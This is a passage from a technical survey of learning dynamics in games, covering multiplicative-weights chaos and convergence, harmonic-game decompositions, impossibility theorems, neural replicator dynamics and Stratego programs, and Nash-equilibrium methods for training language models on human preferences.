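Chaos here is as Tien-Yien Li and James Yorke defined it in 1975. For some uncountable set of starting points, the paths from any two points in the set come arbitrarily close and then separate, infinitely often. Palaiopanos and colleagues had already found an example with b = 0.75 and k = 24.

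The table holds only when both players start with the same probabilities. From any other interior start, play converges at every step size to a pure equilibrium in which the players take different routes. With equal routes and k = 10, players who start at p = 0.6 and q = 0.5 each put probability above 0.998 on a different route after three rounds. Near the two-point cycle, even a one-in-a-million difference between the players grows about 2.2-fold per round, so the cycle breaks up within about 20 rounds. The chaos is therefore a poor prediction of how two players will behave.

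It matters more for a large population in which everyone updates in the same way, because the whole population then follows a single path. *The route to chaos in routing games* (Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues, 2019) studies commuters who split between two routes. The equations are the same, except that b is now the equilibrium share on route 1 and k is proportional to the step size times the total traffic. Enough traffic therefore makes the dynamics unstable for any fixed step size, however small.

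The average share on each route still converges to its equilibrium value. Each round changes the log-odds of route 1 by −k(x − b), and the log-odds stay bounded, so the deviations x − b average to zero. But regret per round stays positive because it is proportional to the average squared deviation. With equal routes and k = 10, the average travel cost is about 50% above the optimum, and it approaches twice the optimum as traffic grows.

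*Ergodic Deviation-Robust Equilibrium under Mirror Descent Learning in Finite Games* (2026) proves that large steps lead to chaos in a similar game where one road has a fixed travel time. *Natural Invariant Measures for Chaotic Game Dynamics* (2026) shows that cycles of a fixed length can attract nearby play at large k, so typical play need not look random despite the chaos.

### When plain MWU converges

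Wang, Acharya and colleagues (2025), in *Last-iterate Convergence for Symmetric, General-sum, 2×2 Games Under The Exponential Weights Dynamic*, determine how exponential weights behaves in symmetric two-action games, where B is the transpose of A. Let e1 be the advantage of the first action over the second when the opponent plays the first, and e2 its advantage when the opponent plays the second. The table leaves out the borderline cases.

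| Game | Start | Limit | Step size |
|---|---|---|---|
| One action is always better | any | the pure equilibrium | any |
| Both want to match | both strategies make the same action better for the opponent | a pure equilibrium | any |
| Both want to match | the strategies make different actions better | a pure or the mixed equilibrium | below 8/(\|e1\| + \|e2\|) |
| Both want to differ | different | a pure equilibrium | any |
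| Both want to differ | identical | the mixed equilibrium | below 8/(\|e1\| + \|e2\|) |

If payoffs lie between −1 and 1, the limit on the step size is at least 2, which corresponds to k = 8 in the route game.

These results fit the potential argument, because every symmetric two-action game is a potential game and has at least one pure equilibrium. Identical players can still end up in different roles. In one of the paper's applications, two banks choose between a low credit threshold with a high interest rate and a high threshold with a low rate. Depending on the payoffs and the starting point, one bank can end up serving riskier customers at the higher rate while the other serves safer customers at the lower rate.

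### Why the forecast backfires

The volume argument that explained chaos in zero-sum games gives the opposite answer in coordination games. In the space of summed payoffs, one round of MWU multiplies the volume of a tiny blob of starting points by about 1 + Cη², with

C = −Σ_i Σ_j x_i y_j (A_ij − (Ay)_i)(B_ij − (B'x)_j)

If B = −A, the two brackets have opposite signs on average, and C is the variance from before. If B = A, C is the negative of that variance, so volume shrinks. In the coordination game, volume changes by a factor of 1 − 16η²p(1 − p)q(1 − q). The factor for matching pennies is the same except that the minus sign before the 16 is a plus.

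Cheung and Piliouras prove that optimism reverses the direction of volume change in both kinds of game. OMWU shrinks volume in zero-sum games and expands it in coordination games, where it is chaotic in the space of summed payoffs. Its forecast adds the latest change in payoffs to each step. That change points towards the equilibrium in matching pennies but away from it in the coordination game, where a player who leans towards heads has just made the opponent lean towards heads too.

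This is less harmful than it may seem. The theorem applies only while each player keeps at least two actions above some minimum probability, and players in a coordination game soon leave that region for a pure equilibrium. The researchers also point out that a set can expand in the space of summed payoffs while the strategies it represents shrink towards a single corner. The harm is clearer when identical players choose between two equal routes. In a calculation near the even mix, OMWU converges only when k is below 8/3, a third of MWU's limit, so the choices of commuters who anticipate each other's moves become unstable with a third of the traffic.

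### Mixed equilibria don't attract

As noted in the folk theorem section, no mixed equilibrium attracts all nearby play under the replicator equation. Wang and colleagues cite proofs that mixed equilibria are unstable under the whole follow-the-regularised-leader family, in both discrete and continuous time.

Each player's summed payoffs change at a rate that depends only on the opponent. If we use the summed payoffs as coordinates, the matrix that describes small movements near an interior equilibrium therefore has zeros along its diagonal, and its eigenvalues add up to zero. They cannot all have negative real parts, as attraction at an exponential rate requires. Taking discrete steps doesn't change this, because a step of size η turns an eigenvalue μ into 1 + ημ, which has absolute value at least 1 unless the real part of μ is negative. If the equilibrium leaves some actions unused, the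 same argument applies to the actions in use.

MWU therefore doesn't converge in a game with only mixed equilibria, except from special starting points. The classic general-sum example is Lloyd Shapley's 1964 game, in which each player picks a number from 1 to 3. The row player wins 1 if the numbers match, the column player wins 1 if the column player's number is one higher (with 1 counting as one higher than 3), and otherwise neither wins. At the only equilibrium, both mix evenly and each earns 1/3. Palaiopanos and colleagues cite an earlier proof that multiplicative updates fail to find the equilibrium of this type of game. Failing to converge can even benefit the players. If they take turns best-responding, they cycle through six pairs of actions where one player always wins, so together they earn 1 a round instead of 2/3.

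### Splitting a game in two

Ozan Candogan and co-authors showed in 2011 that every finite game is the sum of a potential game and a harmonic game. In a harmonic game, the players' gains from switching to any given pair of actions add up to zero, so if one player would gain by moving there, some player would gain by moving away. The split is unique up to changes that don't affect anyone's incentives.

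Two-action games show how this works. As before, write u for A11 + A22 − A12 − A21 and u' for the same combination of the column player's payoffs. The game is a potential game exactly when u = u'. The only harmonic games are multiples of matching pennies, in which u' = −u. In any two-action game, the potential part therefore has strength P = (u + u')/2 and the harmonic part has strength H = (u − u')/2, and

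uu' = P² − H²

When the centre is a valid pair of strategies, small-step play circles it if uu' is negative and leaves it along a saddle if uu' is positive. Equivalently, play circles if H is larger than P in absolute value and leaves if P is larger. For example, if the column player in matching pennies plays for half the stakes, then u = 4 and u' = −2, so P = 1 and H = 3, and the players circle. Games with more actions have no such simple test.

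Legacci, Mertikopoulos and Pradelski (2024), in *A geometric decomposition of finite games*, prove that the replicator equation is recurrent in every harmonic game, so almost every path keeps returning close to its start. They measure distances between strategies with the metric that makes the replicator equation a natural gradient method. Under this metric, the equation preserves volume exactly when the game is harmonic.

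*No-regret learning in harmonic games* (Legacci, Mertikopoulos and colleagues, 2024) uses a wider definition of harmonic games, in which actions can have different weights. It covers matching pennies with unequal stakes and every two-player zero-sum game that has an interior equilibrium. The paper proves recurrence for all follow-the-regularised-leader rules in continuous time. In discrete time, players who add a forecast or a trial step converge to equilibrium from any starting point, and each player's regret stays bounded.

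Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues (2026) prove a convergence rate in *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence Rates for Optimistic Learning in Harmonic Games*. For OMWU in a two-player harmonic game, the KL divergence from the limiting equilibrium after t rounds is at most a constant times exp(−γη²t), where γ depends on the game and the starting point. With more players, the theorem requires a mild condition on the game. The paper also proves that when the game consists of pairwise interactions, the non-optimistic rules move away from an interior equilibrium at a geometric rate, at least until play gets close to the boundary of the strategy space.

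When the game has an interior equilibrium, this result removes the uniqueness assumption from the earlier linear rates for OMWU and identifies the limit. Suppose the row player in matching pennies again has two identical ways of showing heads, and starts with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.2 on these and 0.4 on tails. Play converges to 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2, the equilibrium with the smallest KL divergence from the start. The guarantee requires a step size of at most 1/880, and often much less, but larger steps probably work in practice.

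### What no rule can do

Computing a Nash equilibrium of a general-sum game is believed to be intractable in the worst case, so we should not expect any learning rule to find one quickly in every game. Two theorems show that certain kinds of rule cannot converge in every game, however long the players wait.

In *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) call a continuous-time learning rule uncoupled if the change in a player's strategy depends on everyone's current strategies and that player's own payoffs, but not on the other players' payoffs. They prove that no smooth uncoupled rule converges to the equilibrium at an exponential rate in every game that has a unique equilibrium.

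If the column player's stakes in matching pennies are changed to 0.8 when the row player shows heads and 1.2 when the row player shows tails, the only equilibrium is p = 0.6, q = 0.5. A rule that finds equilibria must stand still there. The row player's payoffs are the same as in the original game, so an uncoupled row player must also stand still at p = 0.6, q = 0.5 in that game. Other stakes give the same result for every p near 1/2. So in the original game, changing p slightly while q stays at 1/2 does not make the row player move, and the same holds for the column player and q. The matrix that describes small movements around the equilibrium again has a zero diagonal, this time for every smooth uncoupled rule that finds equilibria rather than for one family.

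The theorem leaves several ways out:

- A rule may work for a narrower class. Players who know that a game is zero-sum also know the opponent's payoffs.
- A rule may use memory. OMWU converges in both versions of matching pennies because its next move also depends on the previous round's payoffs.
- A rule may aim for an approximate equilibrium, as MWU with forgetting does.
- A rule may search at random. In a 2006 sequel, Hart and Mas-Colell gave an uncoupled rule with a memory of two rounds that finds a pure equilibrium in every game that has one.

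*An Impossibility Theorem in Game Dynamics* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2023) drops the restriction on information. Players may know the whole game and coordinate, as long as their next strategies depend continuously on their current ones. Even so, for some games no such rule can both lead to a Nash equilibrium from every start and keep play at any equilibrium where it starts. The second condition is needed because players could otherwise always head straight for one equilibrium agreed in advance. More precisely, the theorem excludes rules for which the equilibria are the only points that play can return to when arbitrarily small nudges are allowed.

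The games in that proof are degenerate, meaning that small changes to the payoffs destroy the property the proof uses. The researchers conjecture that the problem persists in nondegenerate games if the rule must also be efficiently computable. For approximate equilibria with a small enough error, they prove impossibility for a set of games with positive measure, so a randomly drawn game has some chance of being in that set. These impossibility results don't apply to zero-sum games, because the extragradient method is a continuous function of the current strategies and converges in all of them.

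## What carries over when the strategies are neural networks?

When a neural network plays a game, training changes its parameters, which determine its action probabilities. The payoff is still linear in each player's probabilities but not in the parameters, so gradient play can stop at a point where a player could still gain by changing strategy. Researchers have adapted multiplicative weights (MWU) to networks with some success, most visibly in the board game Stratego. The convergence proofs mostly cover the tabular case, in which a player stores a separate number for every action in every situation.

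### Stopping points that linearity used to rule out

Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Piliouras (2019), in *Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent*, study a simple version of this problem, which they call a hidden bilinear game. Each player controls some parameters, and a smooth function turns these into the player's strategy in an ordinary bilinear game. In hidden matching pennies with one parameter each, p = f(θ) and q = g(φ), and the players move at the rates

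dθ/dt = (slope of f) × 2(2q − 1)
dφ/dt = −(slope of g) × 2(2p − 1)

The first factor is the slope of the player's own curve, and the second is the gradient from ordinary matching pennies. Where the slope is zero, the player stops moving, whatever the payoffs are.

Suppose f has a local maximum of 0.8 and a higher one elsewhere, while g has a local minimum of 0.7 and a lower one elsewhere. If θ and φ are at these two points, then p = 0.8 and q = 0.7. The row player would earn more by raising p, but any small change in θ lowers p. The column player would earn more by lowering q, but any small change in φ raises q. Both players therefore stay where they are, even though the duality gap is 1. The proof that gradient play stops only at equilibria relied on a player being able to move a hundredth of the way to a better strategy and get a hundredth of the gain. Here, no small change in parameters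 moves either player toward a better strategy.

Small disturbances die out at such a point, so play that starts nearby converges to it. Flokas and his co-authors prove that convergence to such a point can occur from a set of starting points with positive measure, in continuous time and with small discrete steps.

A network may also be unable to represent the equilibrium. In one example, the equilibrium is at p = 0.4, but the row player's function sets p to 0.8 plus a fifth of a sigmoid (an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1), so p always exceeds 0.8. Play drifts towards p = 0.8 and a pure strategy for the column player.

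If each strategy is a plain sigmoid of one parameter, the slope is never zero and neither problem arises. But the strategies cycle around an interior equilibrium in continuous time, and discrete steps do not bring them to it either. In two-action games, their time averages do converge to the equilibrium in continuous time.

*Solving Neural Min-Max Games* (Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2025) gives conditions on initialisation, training and network width under which two-layer networks reach a Nash equilibrium. If the networks are wide enough, the two-sided Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition holds with high probability. It requires the squared length of each player's gradient to be at least a fixed multiple of what that player could still gain, so the gradient cannot be zero while the player can still improve. A payoff that is linear in a network's unbounded output cannot satisfy this condition,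 because the possible gain is infinite whenever the gradient is not zero. A hidden matching pennies game would therefore probably need an added curvature term to satisfy it.

### The ordinary policy gradient is not multiplicative weights

Networks that choose among a list of actions usually produce a score for each action and pass the scores through a softmax. If a player stores the scores directly, MWU adds η times each action's payoff to its score. The softmax policy gradient, which follows the derivative of the expected payoff with respect to the scores, instead adds

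η × (probability of the action) × (its payoff − the average payoff)

Subtracting the average payoff doesn't change the softmax, but multiplying by the action's probability does. Suppose a player with two actions puts probability 0.99 on heads, tails earns 0.4 more than heads, and η = 0.1. MWU lowers the log-odds of heads by 0.04. The policy gradient lowers the score of heads by about 0.0004 and raises the score of tails by the same amount, so the log-odds fall by only about 0.0008. The table shows how many rounds each rule takes to return to an even mix if the payoffs stay the same.

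| Starting probability of heads | MWU | Softmax policy gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 55 | about 170 |
| 0.99 | 115 | about 1,350 |
| 0.999 | 173 | about 12,700 |
| 0.999999 | 345 | about 12.5 million |

The time grows with the logarithm of the starting odds under MWU and with the odds themselves under the policy gradient.

Hennes and colleagues demonstrate the effect in matching pennies, against an opponent who shows heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest. MWU has nearly constant regret, while the policy gradient's regret grows roughly like √T, even with the best step size for each game length. If the player also has a forfeit action that always loses, the policy gradient's regret grows linearly in T while MWU's stays constant. In a biased rock-paper-scissors game, the time-averaged strategies of the replicator equation converge to the equilibrium, but those of the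 policy gradient do not.

### Neural Replicator Dynamics

The remedy proposed by Hennes and colleagues, Neural Replicator Dynamics (NeuRD), leaves the softmax out of the gradient. Each round has two steps:

1. For every action, compute the score that MWU would assign next, which is the current score plus η times the action's payoff minus the average payoff.
2. Change the network's parameters by one gradient step that reduces the squared distance between its scores and these targets.

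The parameters θ therefore move by

η Σ_i (gradient of score i) × (payoff of i − average payoff)

The policy gradient uses the gradient of probability i where NeuRD uses the gradient of score i, so their code differs in one line. In the tabular case, NeuRD is exactly MWU. Running it at every decision point of a sequential game gives counterfactual regret minimisation with MWU as the learner, so average play approaches equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games.

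With a network, changing the scores in one situation also changes them in others, so the update no longer matches MWU exactly. Averaging is also awkward, because it requires storing every past network or training another one to imitate the mixture. Hennes and colleagues therefore added entropy regularisation in their network experiments to make the current strategy converge. They trained two-layer networks on two small poker games and the card game Goofspiel, with 40 random initialisations per game, and flipped the sign of all payoffs twice during training. NeuRD converged faster than the policy gradient in all three games, ended closer to equilibrium and was less sensitive to the amount of regularisation. The largest of these games has only 2,124 distinct decision situations.

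NeuRD's updates have higher variance than the policy gradient's in the bandit setting, where an unbiased payoff estimate divides by the probability of the action taken. The policy gradient multiplies the estimate by that same probability, which cancels the division, but NeuRD does not, so its update is a thousand times larger when an action with probability 0.001 is sampled. Morrill, Bowling and colleagues (2022) analyse this variance in *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics* and propose capped estimates that lie between the two rules.

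### DeepNash and what followed

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, in one of more than 10^33 possible ways, and then tries to capture the opponent's flag. The methods behind the poker programs do not scale to this much hidden information. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program called DeepNash with regularised Nash dynamics, which repeats three steps:

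1. Choose a reference strategy for each player. Subtract τ ln(probability / reference probability) from a player's payoff for each action, and add the same quantity to the opponent's payoff, so the game stays zero-sum.
2. Run the replicator equation on the modified game until it settles. The KL divergence from the resting point falls exponentially, at a rate of at least τ.
3. Use the resting point as the new reference.

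In their matching pennies example, both references start at 0.999 on heads, with τ = 0.2. The first resting point is p = 0.896, q = 0.263, and the next two are about (0.47, 0.39) and (0.48, 0.50). The duality gap falls from 2.0 at the start to 1.27, 0.28 and 0.05 at these points. In the tabular case, the resting points provably converge to the equilibrium.

DeepNash replaces the replicator equation with NeuRD updates to a deep network. It trained for up to 7.2 million steps of 768 games each, or about 5.5 billion games in total. Because a softmax never gives an action zero probability, the program occasionally blundered, and an opponent could exploit this by making waiting moves until it did. The researchers therefore set probabilities below a threshold to zero in the last part of training.

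In April 2022, DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked matches against people on the Gravon games site, which put it third in both the site's 2022 and all-time rankings. It also won at least 97% of its games against each of eight earlier Stratego programs. Win rates do not measure how close its strategy is to equilibrium, and the game is too large to compute a best reply that would measure this.

Later work suggests that the special machinery was not essential. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, wrote code to compute exactly how exploitable a strategy is in five games with millions of decision situations. Across 7,000 training runs, regularised Nash dynamics and methods based on fictitious play or counterfactual regret did not outperform well-tuned generic policy gradient methods. One of the generic methods, magnetic mirror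 descent, picks the new strategy π that maximises

(expected payoff) − α KL(π ‖ reference) − (1/η) KL(π ‖ current strategy)

Without the middle term this is MWU. With it, old log-probabilities shrink a little each round, as in the forgetting rule described earlier. The generic methods needed more entropy regularisation than is usual in single-player problems. The extra regularisation probably also helps with the slow recovery shown above, because it keeps probabilities away from zero.

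*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, a Stratego program built on magnetic mirror descent, which Sokota had helped to develop. Training starts with strong regularisation and large updates, and both shrink over time. During a game, the program searches by sampling likely arrangements of the opponent's hidden pieces and applying one more update to the current move. Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated human player, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. Its reinforcement learning took one week on 16 GPUs, at about 1/500 of DeepNash's computing cost.

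Regularisation may not always need so much care. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a program to play a real-time strategy game with plain policy-gradient self-play, using four GPUs for seven days. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. A moving average of the network's parameters consistently played better than the latest parameters. This resembles average play, but the regret argument does not apply because averaging the parameters does not average the action probabilities.

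### Why preferences can need a game

The usual way to train a language model on human preferences is to fit a reward r to each response using the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that people prefer y to y' with probability σ(r(y) − r(y')), where σ is the sigmoid. This implies that preferences are transitive, but a population's preferences can be cyclic even if each person's are transitive. If a third of people rank three responses A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A.

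When preference margins are unequal, giving each response a single reward can rank the wrong one highest. Suppose 90% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C and 60% prefer C to A. If all pairs are compared equally often, the Bradley–Terry model gives A the highest reward because A wins most often overall. But a language model that always answers A loses to C in 60% of comparisons.

Nash learning from human feedback treats the choice as a zero-sum game in which a response's payoff is its chance of winning minus 1/2. In this example, the equilibrium puts probability 1/6 on each of A and B and 2/3 on C. Every response wins half the time against this mixture.

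### Multiplicative weights as a training loss

For this game, MWU multiplies the probability of each response by exp(η × its chance of beating a response drawn from the current policy). *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (2025) extends this to several opponents at once and gives a guarantee of order 1/√T for the average policy. That guarantee is hard to use, since averaging the policies means keeping every version of the language model. The current policy alone is not a safe substitute. In the example, A beats an even mix 60% of the time, so the first update from that mix moves towards A, away from the equilibrium.

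No program can normalise over all possible responses, but the normalising sum cancels in the ratio of two probabilities. After one MWU step, the log-ratio of responses y and y' has changed by

η × (chance that y beats the current policy − chance that y' does)

A program can therefore sample pairs of responses and train the network to change the log-ratio by this amount, with squared error as the loss. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses a loss of this form. If the player stores one score per response and draws pairs uniformly, one gradient step of the right size on this loss is exactly one MWU step. Optimistic MWU (OMWU) needs two such steps per round, one against last round's policy as a forecast and one against the policy just played.

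Their comparison with earlier methods lists the number of rounds each needs to reach a duality gap of δ, ignoring logarithmic factors. The third column shows whether the guarantee covers the final policy, which is the one a developer would deploy.

| Method | Rounds | Final policy? | Gradient steps per update |
|---|---|---|---|
| MWU | 1/δ² | no | one |
| SPPO (self-play) | 1/δ² | no | many |
| MPO (magnetic mirror descent) | 1/δ² | yes | many |
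| ONPO (optimistic) | 1/δ | no | many |
| EGPO (extragradient) | 1/δ | yes | one |
| OMWU | ln(1/δ) | yes | one |

The entry for OMWU hides constants that depend on the game, and they can be very large.

### What the optimistic result proves

Chen and colleagues assume that some equilibrium gives every response positive probability. Under this assumption, OMWU converges from any interior start if the step size is below 1/(2L), where L is the largest absolute payoff. After a waiting period, the KL divergence shrinks by at least a constant fraction per round.

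The theorem holds even when a game has many equilibria, and preference games often have infinitely many. The preference matrix is minus its own transpose, so its rank is even. If the number of responses is even and some equilibrium gives every response positive probability, the rank is at least two below the number of responses, and there are infinitely many equilibria. Play converges to the equilibrium with the smallest KL divergence from the starting strategy. If that strategy is uniform, this is the most even equilibrium.

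The proof is again hardest near the false rest points of MWU, where the KL divergence hardly falls. Chen and colleagues add a second quantity that tracks the growing log-probability of a rare response that would earn more there, and show that a combination of the two keeps falling. The waiting period and the rate after it then depend only polynomially on the smallest equilibrium probability ε, whereas the bounds of Wei and colleagues were exponential in 1/ε. The lower bound of Lazarsfeld and colleagues does not rule this out, since it limits only rates that hold from the first round.

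For language models, the full-support assumption is a serious obstacle. It implies that every response wins exactly half the time against the equilibrium, but a string of random characters would not. The assumption could hold only for a short list of comparably good responses. Even then, the bound on the waiting period grows like 1/ε⁶. With a thousand responses, ε is at most 0.001, so this factor alone is at least 10^18. Chen and colleagues say their bounds are not tight, and actual play may be much faster.

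The experiments tested the rules on randomly generated preference matrices, most built to have a full-support equilibrium. With 10 responses and one stored score each, OMWU converged linearly on every matrix. With 100 responses and a neural network policy, where the theorem does not apply, it still did better than the other methods. The regularised methods levelled off at a gap set by their regularisation strength. The three methods that need many gradient steps per update did not converge with ten steps per update, and were already several times slower to run. The researchers lacked the computing resources to repeat the test on a language model.
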